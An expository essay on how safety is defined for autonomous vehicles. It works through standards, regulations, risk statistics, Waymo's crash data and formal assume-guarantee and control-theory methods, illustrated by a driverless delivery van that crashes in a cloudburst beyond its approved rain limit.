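# Defining safety for autonomous systems: constraints, specified environments and self-policing of capability limits

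## Background: hazards, safety cases and the work a human supervisor does

An autonomous system is a machine that does its task without a person operating or supervising it. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and some drones, ships and medical devices come close. Safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep machines from hurting people, developed around equipment run by pilots, drivers and plant operators, and its vocabulary still reflects their role. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen trace assumptions about a human driver through the main automotive safety standards and ask what "safe" should mean when there is no driver. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about the answer, mostly over road vehicles, because driverless cars are already on public streets.

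Safety is hard to define partly because people use the word differently. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that people can agree that safe automated vehicles are important while meaning different things by "safe". In everyday English, a safe person is in no danger at all. Engineers assume that complicated machines sometimes fail, and they call a machine safe when the remaining risk is low enough to tolerate. The word does not specify how low that risk must be, or under what conditions.

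### The basic terms

Take a driverless delivery van. It carries parcels around one town, nobody rides in it, and it has official approval to drive in rain of up to 10 mm per hour. (An hour of such rain would leave a centimetre of water on flat ground if none of it drained away.)

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. ISO 26262, the main standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, counts only physical injury to people. If the van scrapes a parked car, that is harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 26262.

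A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a van's tendency to brake late on wet roads. It can exist for years without hurting anyone, because braking late on an empty street does no harm. If the van brakes late while a pedestrian is on the crossing, engineers call that a hazardous event, and it leads to harm unless someone or something prevents the collision.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Nolte and colleagues break the probability into three parts: how often the hazard shows itself, how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how likely it is that someone or something will bring the event under control. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the van brakes late at one stop in 1,000, a pedestrian is close in front at one stop in 50, and in nine such cases out of ten the pedestrian jumps clear. The chance of hitting somebody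 is then

1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 per stop.

A fleet that makes half a million stops a month would hit about one pedestrian a month on average. The size of that risk depends on how severe the collisions are, since being hit at walking pace is usually much less harmful than being hit at 50 km/h. Multiplying the three figures also assumes that they are independent, which may well be false in bad weather. Heavy rain makes late braking more common, and pedestrians who lower their umbrellas against it are slower to jump out of the way.

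Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and "controllability", and the rating determines how much they must do about it. In an ordinary car, much of the controllability comes from the driver, who can brake or steer out of trouble when a component misbehaves. Removing the driver therefore changes the rating, even if every component works exactly as before. Koopman and Widen note that controllability is hard to rate for a vehicle with no one in it.

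A safety case is a step-by-step argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. The argument must show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". This is the usual wording, which UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, adopted from a British defence standard. For the van, one part of the argument might be that it stops for pedestrians in rain of up to 10 mm per hour, supported by results from a wet test track, simulations and supervised runs through the town.

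Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement for automated vehicles. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, put the draft out for comment, it listed a valid safety case among the requirements (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The law firm Sidley describes the safety case as the draft's organising mechanism, through which the manufacturer shows that it has identified and reduced the hazards and has tested the system enough for its intended use (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions, under two treaties. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026), one version will count as adopted unless more than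 a fifth of its treaty's parties object within six months.

For an automated vehicle, the "given environment" is called the operational design domain, or ODD, which means the conditions the maker designed the system to work in. The definition in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, mentions restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic. The van's ODD might be a particular set of streets, at any hour, in rain of up to 10 mm per hour. A numerical rain limit is realistic, since a commented draft of the EU rules from the European Commission (2021) lists maximum rainfall among possible operating limits, along with wind speed, snowfall, brightness and the depth of water a vehicle may drive through.

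*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the industry's terms, likens the ODD to a promise: by stating it, together with the level of automation, the developer tells the public what the system can do. The promise covers performance inside the ODD's limits, but a person or system still has to keep the vehicle within them. If the limit for rain is 10 mm per hour, for example, someone or something has to keep a van from driving in heavier rain.

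### Watching, standing by, or absent

The industry sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The official definitions are in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), though most people use the name of its American equivalent, SAE J3016. For safety, the relevant difference between the levels is what a human has to do while the automation is running.

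Up to Level 2, a person must watch the road the whole time. The car may steer and control its speed, but the person is still the driver, and must also supervise the automation and step in the moment something looks wrong. At Level 3, the person may look away but must be ready to take over when the system asks or when something has obviously broken. The ISO/SAE text's example is a feature that drives in dense traffic on a motorway. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to watch the road or be ready to take over. If the system cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, by itself. Level 4 works only within an ODD, such as a mapped city centre, while a Level 5 vehicle could go anywhere.

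These levels describe the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. Someone who reads messages while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, though a negligent one, and the car's level does not change.

The van is a Level 4 vehicle with nobody on board to watch or stand by. People can still be involved remotely, and robotaxi companies keep staff on call who deal with their vehicles over a data link. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* separates six jobs that people do around such machines: operating, supervising, deciding, responding to incidents, standing by and maintaining. The distinction between supervising and deciding matters most here. A supervisor watches continuously and intervenes without being asked, while a decider waits for the system to send a question, such as whether a traffic light is red or green, and answers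 it. Both can be people at screens in an office, but they protect against different failures. If the van's software does not register that the rain has become too heavy, it sends no question for a remote decider to answer.

Legal arrangements for supervising driverless vehicles differ between jurisdictions. *Automated Driving Roles*, an international glossary of legal and technical terms, describes a Swiss "operator" who supervises driverless vehicles remotely and can approve manoeuvres that the system proposes. In Britain, a 2024 act provides for licensed companies that must detect and respond to problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board, though the licensing scheme is not yet fully in force. Under the EU regulation, a remote operator can tell a vehicle to stop safely but may not drive it. We assume that the van has the more limited kind of support, in which staff respond when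 its software requests help but nobody monitors the whole journey.

### What a driver does besides driving

The EU regulation's definition of the dynamic driving task follows the industry's usual one. It covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations. A system could therefore perform the entire dynamic driving task without having any part in deciding whether to set out.

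Human drivers routinely decide whether it is safe to drive. They may stay at home because of the weather, a worn tyre or their own tiredness. If fog comes down during a journey, they slow down, turn back or pull over until it clears. They rely on a rough sense of their own limits and the car's, rather than a list of permitted conditions, and the designers of ordinary cars count on them to do so. Koopman and Widen find the same reliance on human judgement in aviation, where a safety argument may cover only certain weather, with the pilot responsible for avoiding the rest.

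Drivers also notice surprises, such as a mattress in the road, a loose horse, or someone in ordinary clothes waving traffic away from a fallen cable. Driving lessons don't cover these cases individually, but people mostly manage them because they know a great deal about the world beyond driving.

Human drivers also deal with misuse. *Car Drivers Do More than Drive* (2019) gives the example of a child who sticks their head out of the window of a moving car. In a family car an adult stops the child, but if a driverless taxi carries unaccompanied children, someone has to anticipate this. The person in the driver's seat can also misuse the car, for instance by switching on a motorway-only feature on a road with cross traffic. The delivery van has no passengers, but a shop assistant can still overload it and a teenager can hang on to the back.

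Drivers also have to interpret rules. A driver stops fully at a stop sign even when the junction is empty, but will cross a solid line when a police officer waves traffic across it. Koopman and Widen describe a lane that looks open but is meant for construction vehicles, where the only clue is a set of "road closed" signs in the lanes beside it. To interpret the signs correctly, a driver needs some understanding of what the people who put them up intended.

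Last, drivers make way for others, for example by pulling over for a fire engine. Some do more than the rules require. A driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead may take another route to avoid adding to the jam around it. A vehicle that stops in its lane avoids a crash but may hold up an ambulance.

Human drivers do all of this imperfectly. They set out drunk, drive too fast in fog and block ambulances, and Koopman and Widen grant that people make every type of mistake that robotaxis have made. But without a driver, these jobs still have to be done, and each passes to the software, the remote staff, whoever sends the vehicle out, or nobody. A dispatcher at the depot can check the forecast before the van leaves, but no person is assigned to watch the weather once it is on the road.

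### The van in the cloudburst

One afternoon the van leaves the depot in light drizzle. The forecast gives no reason to keep it back. Twenty minutes into the trip, a cloudburst brings rain at 20 mm per hour, twice the limit in the van's approval. The van keeps driving, brakes too late at a junction and hits a cyclist.

Was it an unsafe van, or a safe van outside its conditions?

The second answer is defensible. The maker claimed that the van drives acceptably in rain of up to 10 mm per hour, and the tests support this. A crash at 20 mm per hour does not contradict the claim or the tests. Similarly, a ladder rated for 100 kg is not defective just because it buckles under 200 kg. But people choose to climb ladders and can read the label first, whereas the cyclist had no say in the van's limit and probably did not know it existed. Cloudbursts are also normal weather, so on the opposing view,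 a van that keeps going in rain it cannot handle is faulty even if it performs well in light rain.

If the van had a driver, most people would say that the driver should have pulled over, and they could still consider the van safe. Without a driver, we have to blame the van, or the company that deployed it, for not stopping, or else treat the failure as outside the question of safety.

Whether the van was safe determines what evidence its maker had to give the public. If it was safe, the maker had to provide evidence about driving in rain of up to 10 mm per hour and could leave the rest to others. If it was unsafe, the maker also had to provide evidence about how the van detects that the rain has passed the limit and what it does next.

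Three definitions of safety are relevant to the case. The first, and the most common in engineering standards, is based on acceptable risk. A system is safe if society is willing to accept the risk that remains after its makers have worked to reduce it. The second ties safety to a specified environment, so the claim "this van is safe" is complete only if it includes the conditions. The two often appear together, as in UL 4600, where "safe" means acceptable risk as defined by a safety case, which is written for a given environment. Koopman and Widen proposed the third in 2024. Under their definition, a system is acceptably safe when it meets a set of constraints that the people it affects have placed on it, and the definition has no clause about the environment.

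## Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

Carmakers and their regulators mostly use the definition based on acceptable risk. ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". The terms in that phrase have their own definitions, which Koopman and Widen set out as a chain. The table applies the chain to a fault in the delivery van's brake controller.

| Term | Definition in ISO 26262 | In the van |
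|---|---|---|
| Safety | "absence of unreasonable risk" | No fault leaves a risk that society would reject |
| Unreasonable risk | risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts" | The town would not put up with a collision a month from faulty brakes |
| Risk | probability of harm combined with its severity | How often the fault injures people, and how badly |
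| Hazard | "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior" | Late braking that results from the fault |
| Malfunctioning behaviour | "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent" | The controller brakes half a second later than its designers meant it to |

The last row limits all the others. A hazard counts only if the vehicle departs from its design, so a van that does exactly what its designers intended has no hazards in this sense, however badly it drives. Koopman and Widen note that this implicitly assumes a perfectly implemented design is safe. That assumption works tolerably well for a brake controller in an ordinary car because the driver decides when to brake, whereas the van's design includes those decisions.

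The definition of unreasonable risk contains no number and leaves the threshold to society. In practice, engineers list the hazards, rate each one and reduce it until it is acceptable by itself. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks, though UL 4600 recommends it. Twenty unrelated hazards that each injure one person every ten years would together injure two people a year.

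### Hazards with nothing broken

ISO 21448, published in 2022, keeps the definitions of safety and risk but changes the definition of a hazard. It covers harm from any hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, even if every part works as designed. Engineers call this field "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

One source of such hazards is an incomplete specification. The van's designers may have written requirements for pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users but never thought of two people carrying a wardrobe across the road. The other source is a technical limitation. A working camera may fail to detect someone in a dark coat 40 metres away in rain of 8 mm per hour, which is within the van's approved conditions. ISO 21448 calls a circumstance that exposes either weakness, such as the wardrobe or the rain, a triggering condition.

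Under the standard, engineers search for hazardous scenarios they do not yet know about, deal with the ones they find, and repeat the search until the remaining risk is reasonable. Knowing when to stop is hard because nobody can count the scenarios the search has missed. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that gaps in knowledge are inevitable on open roads and lead to incomplete requirements, and therefore to incomplete tests. Developers can reduce the resulting risk but cannot eliminate it.

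Even lawmakers confuse ISO 26262 with ISO 21448. Nolte and colleagues found that a German regulation requires automated vehicles to stay at least three seconds from a collision at junctions, and refers manufacturers who deviate from this to ISO 26262, which covers electrical faults. But a van may pull out too closely in front of another car without any electrical fault, and that problem belongs under ISO 21448.

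### Absolute and relative safety

Nolte and colleagues distinguish the everyday meaning of "safe", which is absolute and means free of risk, from the engineering meaning, which is relative because it depends on a criterion for how much risk is tolerable.

A single German regulation contains both an absolute and a relative limit on risk. Under one provision, the authorities must withdraw a vehicle's permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Read literally, this would ban every automated vehicle on the road, and every ordinary car if it applied to them. A delivery van could comply by never leaving the depot, but then it couldn't make deliveries. Another provision allows risk up to the level typical of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues object that a developer cannot tell from these provisions which trade-offs are legal.

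Absolute wording is more plausible where vehicles move slowly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires automated valet parking to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in the car's path. The general EU rules allow a collision if someone cuts in too late for braking to prevent it. Valet parking is limited to 30 km/h, which makes the stricter rule easier to meet. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect, so some judgement about acceptable risk remains.

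### The human driver as a yardstick

Defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk requires a criterion for "unreasonable", and regulators have generally chosen human driving. In their 2025 review, Nolte and colleagues found that neither UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, nor EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, defines "safety" or "risk". According to the review, both define only what makes a risk unreasonable, and they do so by comparing the automated vehicle with a "competently and carefully driven" manual one.

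The EU text sets a looser standard than competent and careful driving. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the ODD, and manually driven vehicles include those with drunk, tired or distracted drivers. Competent and careful driving appears only later, among the data that manufacturers should take into account when they set their acceptance criteria. The EU's March 2026 amendment changed several definitions but not that of unreasonable risk.

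The comparison also applies only "within the ODD", so it excludes the van's crash in the cloudburst, although the EU rules separately require a response at the edge of the ODD.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher bar. A vehicle must travel to an "acceptably safe standard", which ministers spell out in a statement of safety principles. They must design the principles to secure safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The draft statement, in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, while industry respondents objected that nobody had defined one or could measure it. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should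 go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

The new UN rules use nearly the same standard. As the UK government quotes them, they require, as a "general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses the older wording, in which the manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

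None of this defines the careful and competent driver. A proposal for the accompanying UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, without presuming that any one method is better than another. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain's draft lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, that officials can test before a vehicle goes on sale.

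### Positive risk balance

The criterion known as positive risk balance compares an automated vehicle's total harm with that of human drivers. A report for the German transport ministry made it prominent, proposing it alongside other ethical limits. Koopman and Widen observe that the industry usually picks this criterion and drops the rest.

Positive risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk can differ, though people often treat them as the same thing and the EU definition practically merges them. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become much more dangerous, yet an American regulator looking for defects to recall would have nothing to act on, because the cars have no particular defect that an engineer could find and fix. Conversely, a fleet with an excellent overall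 record may have one specific, fixable fault that a regulator would rightly refuse to tolerate.

The basic measurement is a ratio of rates:

reduction in crashes = 1 − (automated crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

The human rate is the difficult part of the comparison. Koopman says a fair comparison has to control for location, weather, traffic, road type, the drivers' age and habits, and the cars' equipment. A new robotaxi with airbags and automatic emergency braking, driving slowly on good roads, will look safer than a human-driven fleet that includes 20-year-old cars on icy lanes, even if the robotaxi's software is mediocre.

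### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the most important outcome, but they are rare. If the human benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the average for American roads, how far must a fleet drive without a death before its makers can claim that it matches human drivers?

Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is then

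P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

The usual test asks for 95% confidence. This means that a fleet no better than the benchmark would have at most a 5% chance of getting through the whole distance without a death. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 3.00 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

If one death occurs, the same test requires about 435 million miles. Even a fleet that is twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a death during the test is weak evidence that the fleet is dangerous.

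A stricter benchmark takes more driving to verify. If careful and competent drivers had half the average death rate, a fleet would need 550 million death-free miles to show that it matched them. A footnote in the EU regulation suggests an indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same calculation, a fleet would need 30 million death-free hours to show that it met this rate, or 900 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

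Nobody can collect this evidence until large numbers of vehicles are on the road. The UK government gives this as one reason for leaving a numerical target out of its draft. It expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, and collision figures to become available only after officials have made their decision. It also points out that crash rates vary between types of road and that some police forces' records are unreliable.

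The formula also assumes that the fleet stays the same. Koopman warns that every software update, equipment change or new service area can make past miles less predictive. A company could complete its 275 million miles and then install a faulty update that those miles never tested.

### Waymo's record

The largest published test of positive risk balance comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. In September 2026, Waymo reported results for more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Waymo gives all the figures as reductions relative to human benchmarks and counts crashes regardless of fault.

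| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo reports a difference of 841 injury crashes. Combined with the 82% reduction, this implies about 1,025 such crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 185 for Waymo's vehicles. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Because injury crashes are more common than deaths, they allow a clear comparison much sooner.

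The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation, but its announcement combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show that the miles were free of deaths. Waymo also compares its vehicles with human driving on surface streets, excluding motorways, while the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all kinds of road. The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely but is not a direct measure of it.

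Outsiders have examined Waymo's safety record, mostly using data that the company supplied. The UK government reviewed earlier research covering 56.7 million miles, which showed an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes. It also cited a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which showed 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. It concluded that current deployments do better than the average human driver, but that the findings concern one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain.

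Quartz (2026) covered a later set of results, for 220 million miles up to March, and noted that the research was peer-reviewed and done in collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also reported analysts' caveat that the vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore strongly supports the claim that Waymo's vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers on such roads, but it doesn't support the same claim about, for example, a new company's delivery van in heavy rain.

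### What the definition gets right, and what an average hides

Defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk has several strengths. It requires developers to acknowledge that some people will be hurt and to justify how many. With a human benchmark, safety is also measurable, at least once a fleet has driven enough. The definition also suits the law, since American regulators already order recalls for defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and lawmakers can tighten the threshold as technology improves without redefining safety.

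This flexibility leaves room for argument about what should count. SAE, the engineering society that defined the automation levels, made a proposal for the UN guidance in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under that proposal, a performance problem would be an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity made it one within the declared ODD. Manufacturers would not have to treat every minor lapse as a safety defect, but whoever estimates the frequency would have a lot of discretion.

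The main complaint is that an average doesn't show who is harmed or how. Koopman gives a deliberately extreme example. Suppose automated vehicles replaced every car in America and road deaths fell from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims were children on marked crossings outside schools, hit by speeding vehicles that had run red lights. The risk balance would be strongly positive, but hardly anyone would call the vehicles safe. The same problem arises in less extreme cases, such as total deaths halving while pedestrian deaths double.

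This is a stronger objection to positive risk balance than to the ISO 26262 definition. Under "valid societal moral concepts", we can surely call the deaths of those children unacceptable, whatever the total. But an engineer cannot tell in advance from this wording which patterns of harm society will reject, and the usual human benchmark does not measure them.

One remedy is to break the average down by group, as Waymo does for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Its figures show no sign that its vehicles have shifted risk onto those groups. Britain's draft principles would make it a general requirement to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, notes that human drivers' performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions, so comparing aggregates can also mask important differences in human driving.

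Breaking down the injuries still misses dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. A van that runs a red light at an empty junction adds nothing to the crash statistics, and neither does one that blocks a fire engine, unless someone can trace a death to the delay. Nolte and colleagues think the existing framework can cover such behaviour if "harm" includes damage to other things people value, such as mobility and obedience to the law. They think the British act leaves room for this broader definition, since it also deals with traffic infractions and inconvenience to the public. Engineers would then have to decide how much weight to give a blocked fire engine relative to a broken leg, or else stop adding the harms together.

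## Safety relative to a specified environment

The EU's comparison with human drivers applies only inside the ODD. Engineers tied safety claims to a stated environment long before anyone approved a driverless vehicle. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) described a safety case as a documented argument that a system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". The paper dealt with industrial hazards, and the safety case had grown out of the nuclear industry. A reactor or chemical plant stays in one place, so its environment is fairly easy to specify.

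Almost the same phrase appears in Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for suppliers to the British armed forces. The 2007 edition, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, includes the environment in its definitions of both "safe" and "safety case". It defines a system as safe when its risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and it meets the relevant rules, "in a given application in a given operating environment".

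That edition defines the operating environment as all the external conditions a system is exposed to at any moment. For the delivery van, this would include the cloudburst. But the contractor also has to define the environment in advance, in agreement with the official responsible for the system's safety. The real environment matches that definition only while someone keeps the system within the specified conditions.

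The current edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) has a shorter definition of "safe" that doesn't mention the environment, but its safety case still covers "a given application in a given environment". If the contract requires it, the supplier also writes a "command summary" for the commanding officer or manager who runs the system, listing the assumptions and limitations for safe use.

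UL 4600 adopted the definition of a safety case, but it covers vehicles that have no such person in charge of each trip. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that nobody supervises the driving or is expected to intervene. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the standard prompts developers to think about exceptional conditions, but they would drop the clause about a given environment, partly because the definition does not assign anyone to keep the vehicle in that environment.

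For road vehicles, the operational design domain (ODD) takes the place of "a given environment", so the van's safety case covers only the streets chosen for it and the rain it is permitted to drive in. Medical regulators use a device's "intended use" similarly. The defence ministry both agrees to the environment and commands the people who use the equipment, whereas no one controls the weather in the van's town.

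### The claim as a formula

Computer scientists write this kind of claim as an assume-guarantee specification, A → G, where A is an assumption about the environment and G is a guarantee about the system. For the van, A is "the rain stays at or below 10 mm per hour" and G is "the van does not collide with anyone". The arrow means "if A, then G", which in classical logic is the same as "A is false or G is true".

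| Rain | What the van does | A → G |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm per hour | Avoids a collision | True |
| 8 mm per hour | Hits someone | False |
| 20 mm per hour | Avoids a collision | True |
| 20 mm per hour | Hits someone | True |

The last row represents the crash in the cloudburst. The formula is true there only because its assumption is false, so logicians call it "vacuously true". It would still be true if the van had accelerated towards the cyclist.

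The formula gives even odder results when it covers a period of time. Suppose the van hits a pedestrian on a dry Monday, and on Thursday the rain exceeds the limit for five minutes. The assumption that the rain stays within the limit all week is then false, so the formula is true for the week despite Monday's collision. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a stricter reading, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Monday's collision then counts as a failure. Another option is to apply A → G separately at each moment, so that the guarantee lapses only while the rain exceeds the limit.

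Reactive synthesis software constructs a controller automatically from a specification. It may treat everything the specification allows as equally good, including behaviour that no sensible engineer would design. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that has to work only when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the controller might serve none of them, even though it could have delayed a few and handled the rest. The software might have produced this behaviour at random, or because it made the circuit smaller.

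A controller can also satisfy the formula by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. The van can't make it rain, but it could break an assumption that cyclists stay at least a metre away. If it passed a cyclist at half a metre, its guarantee would no longer apply.

### Staying inside a safe set

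Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, has its own version of the claim. A state describes the system at one moment, for example by the van's speed and its distance from an obstacle. A disturbance is anything outside the controller's command that affects the next state. Engineers look for a set of safe states, S, with the following property:

for every state in S, some control action keeps the next state in S, whatever the disturbance, provided that the disturbance stays within a stated bound.

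They call S an invariant set. If the van starts in S and always takes a suitable action, it never leaves.

Suppose the van can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, and rain of up to 10 mm per hour reduces this by at most 3 m/s². The van can then always brake at 5 m/s² or more. If it is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, S contains every state in which

distance to the obstacle ≥ *v*² ÷ (2 × 5)

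At 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the van needs 10 metres to stop. If it brakes as soon as it reaches that distance, it stops in time and never leaves S.

If rain of 20 mm per hour reduces the braking by 4 m/s² instead of 3, the van needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at about 16 km/h. The proof no longer applies, but the calculation, unlike A → G, still shows how severe the collision is. It also shows that an extra 2.5 metres of braking distance would have prevented it.

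Engineers can build in a margin for disturbances they expect. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) consider occasional disturbances that the model leaves out, and look for controllers that withstand as many of them as possible.

### Assumptions about other road users

The van's driving doesn't affect the rain, but other road users react to the van and make mistakes of their own. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, give the example of a car surrounded by traffic. It can do nothing to prevent a neighbouring car from swerving into it. Since they couldn't guarantee that a car would never be in an accident, they aimed for one that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive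 Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules.

The simplest rule sets the minimum gap behind another car:

gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*h*

Here *v* is the van's speed, *u* is the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* is the van's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the van accelerates at its maximum rate, *a*, throughout the response time. The first two terms give the distance it covers in that time. The third is the distance it then needs to stop at a comfortable braking rate, *b*. The last term subtracts the distance the car in front covers while braking as hard as it can, at rate *h*.

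Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. With a response time of half a second, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *h* = 8 m/s², the gap is

7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.25 ≈ 23.1 metres

The van will not hit the car in front if it keeps at least this gap and brakes as the rule prescribes whenever the gap is about to become too small. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this result as "conditional safety". One condition is that the car in front brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², the van needs a gap of 25.6 metres, and at 23.1 metres the van could hit it even while following the rule.

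*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proofs require other road users to keep to certain constraints too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a further result, called "utopia", in which no accidents happen if everyone follows the rules. They also left some of the numbers for developers to settle with regulators. Assuming that others brake harder makes the van safer but also makes it leave longer gaps, and a very cautious van can confuse drivers and block traffic.

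IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, lists the minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) discusses whether a vehicle should allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes foreseeable. If it had to allow for every possible jump, it would have to pass a busy pavement at little more than a crawl.

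The companion guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), covers how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check them against the model's output. Updating makes sense because a child chasing a ball is more likely to run into the road than an adult waiting at a bus stop. But even a well-chosen assumption excludes some behaviour that will eventually occur, and the guarantee does not cover collisions caused by that behaviour.

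### Why safety claims have limits

Without assumptions about the environment, engineers could prove very little. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) note that initial specifications are often unrealisable, meaning that no system could satisfy them, and that a common reason is incomplete assumptions. For example, "The van is never in a collision" is unrealisable if a lorry may ram it from behind. Their method finds an assumption that makes the specification achievable while restricting the environment as little as possible. It first rules out the smallest possible set of moves by the environment and then, if necessary, requires that the environment not neglect certain other moves forever.

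Proofs can also replace some of the mileage that statistical evidence requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a target of one death per billion hours, which they estimated would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate. A proof of the driving rules requires none of those miles, but developers still have to test the sensors and check that the assumptions are realistic.

Tests also need a defined scope. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model of software failure, a fault causes a failure only when the inputs trigger it, so changing the inputs can greatly change the failure rate. If the van has a braking fault that appears only in rain above 15 mm per hour, a million miles in drizzle will not reveal it. A test report that omits the weather would mislead readers about what the tests had shown.

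Contracts also need limits, to divide responsibility between suppliers. Under the defence standard, suppliers record what they assume about neighbouring systems and what others may assume about theirs. A radar supplier might guarantee a certain accuracy as long as the voltage stays within limits, leaving the generator's supplier responsible for the voltage. According to the standard's notes, such a scheme "will not be infallible". It also requires someone to be responsible on each side of the boundary. If the van's maker disclaims responsibility for heavy rain, the cyclist is no safer unless someone else accepts that responsibility.

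To show what an assumption excludes, Bishop and Bloomfield suggest estimating how often it will fail and including that figure in the safety claim. Their example is a plant that is safe provided at least two feed pumps are available. If engineers know the probability of having fewer than two, they can state the chance of a year's safe operation without assuming that at least two will be available.

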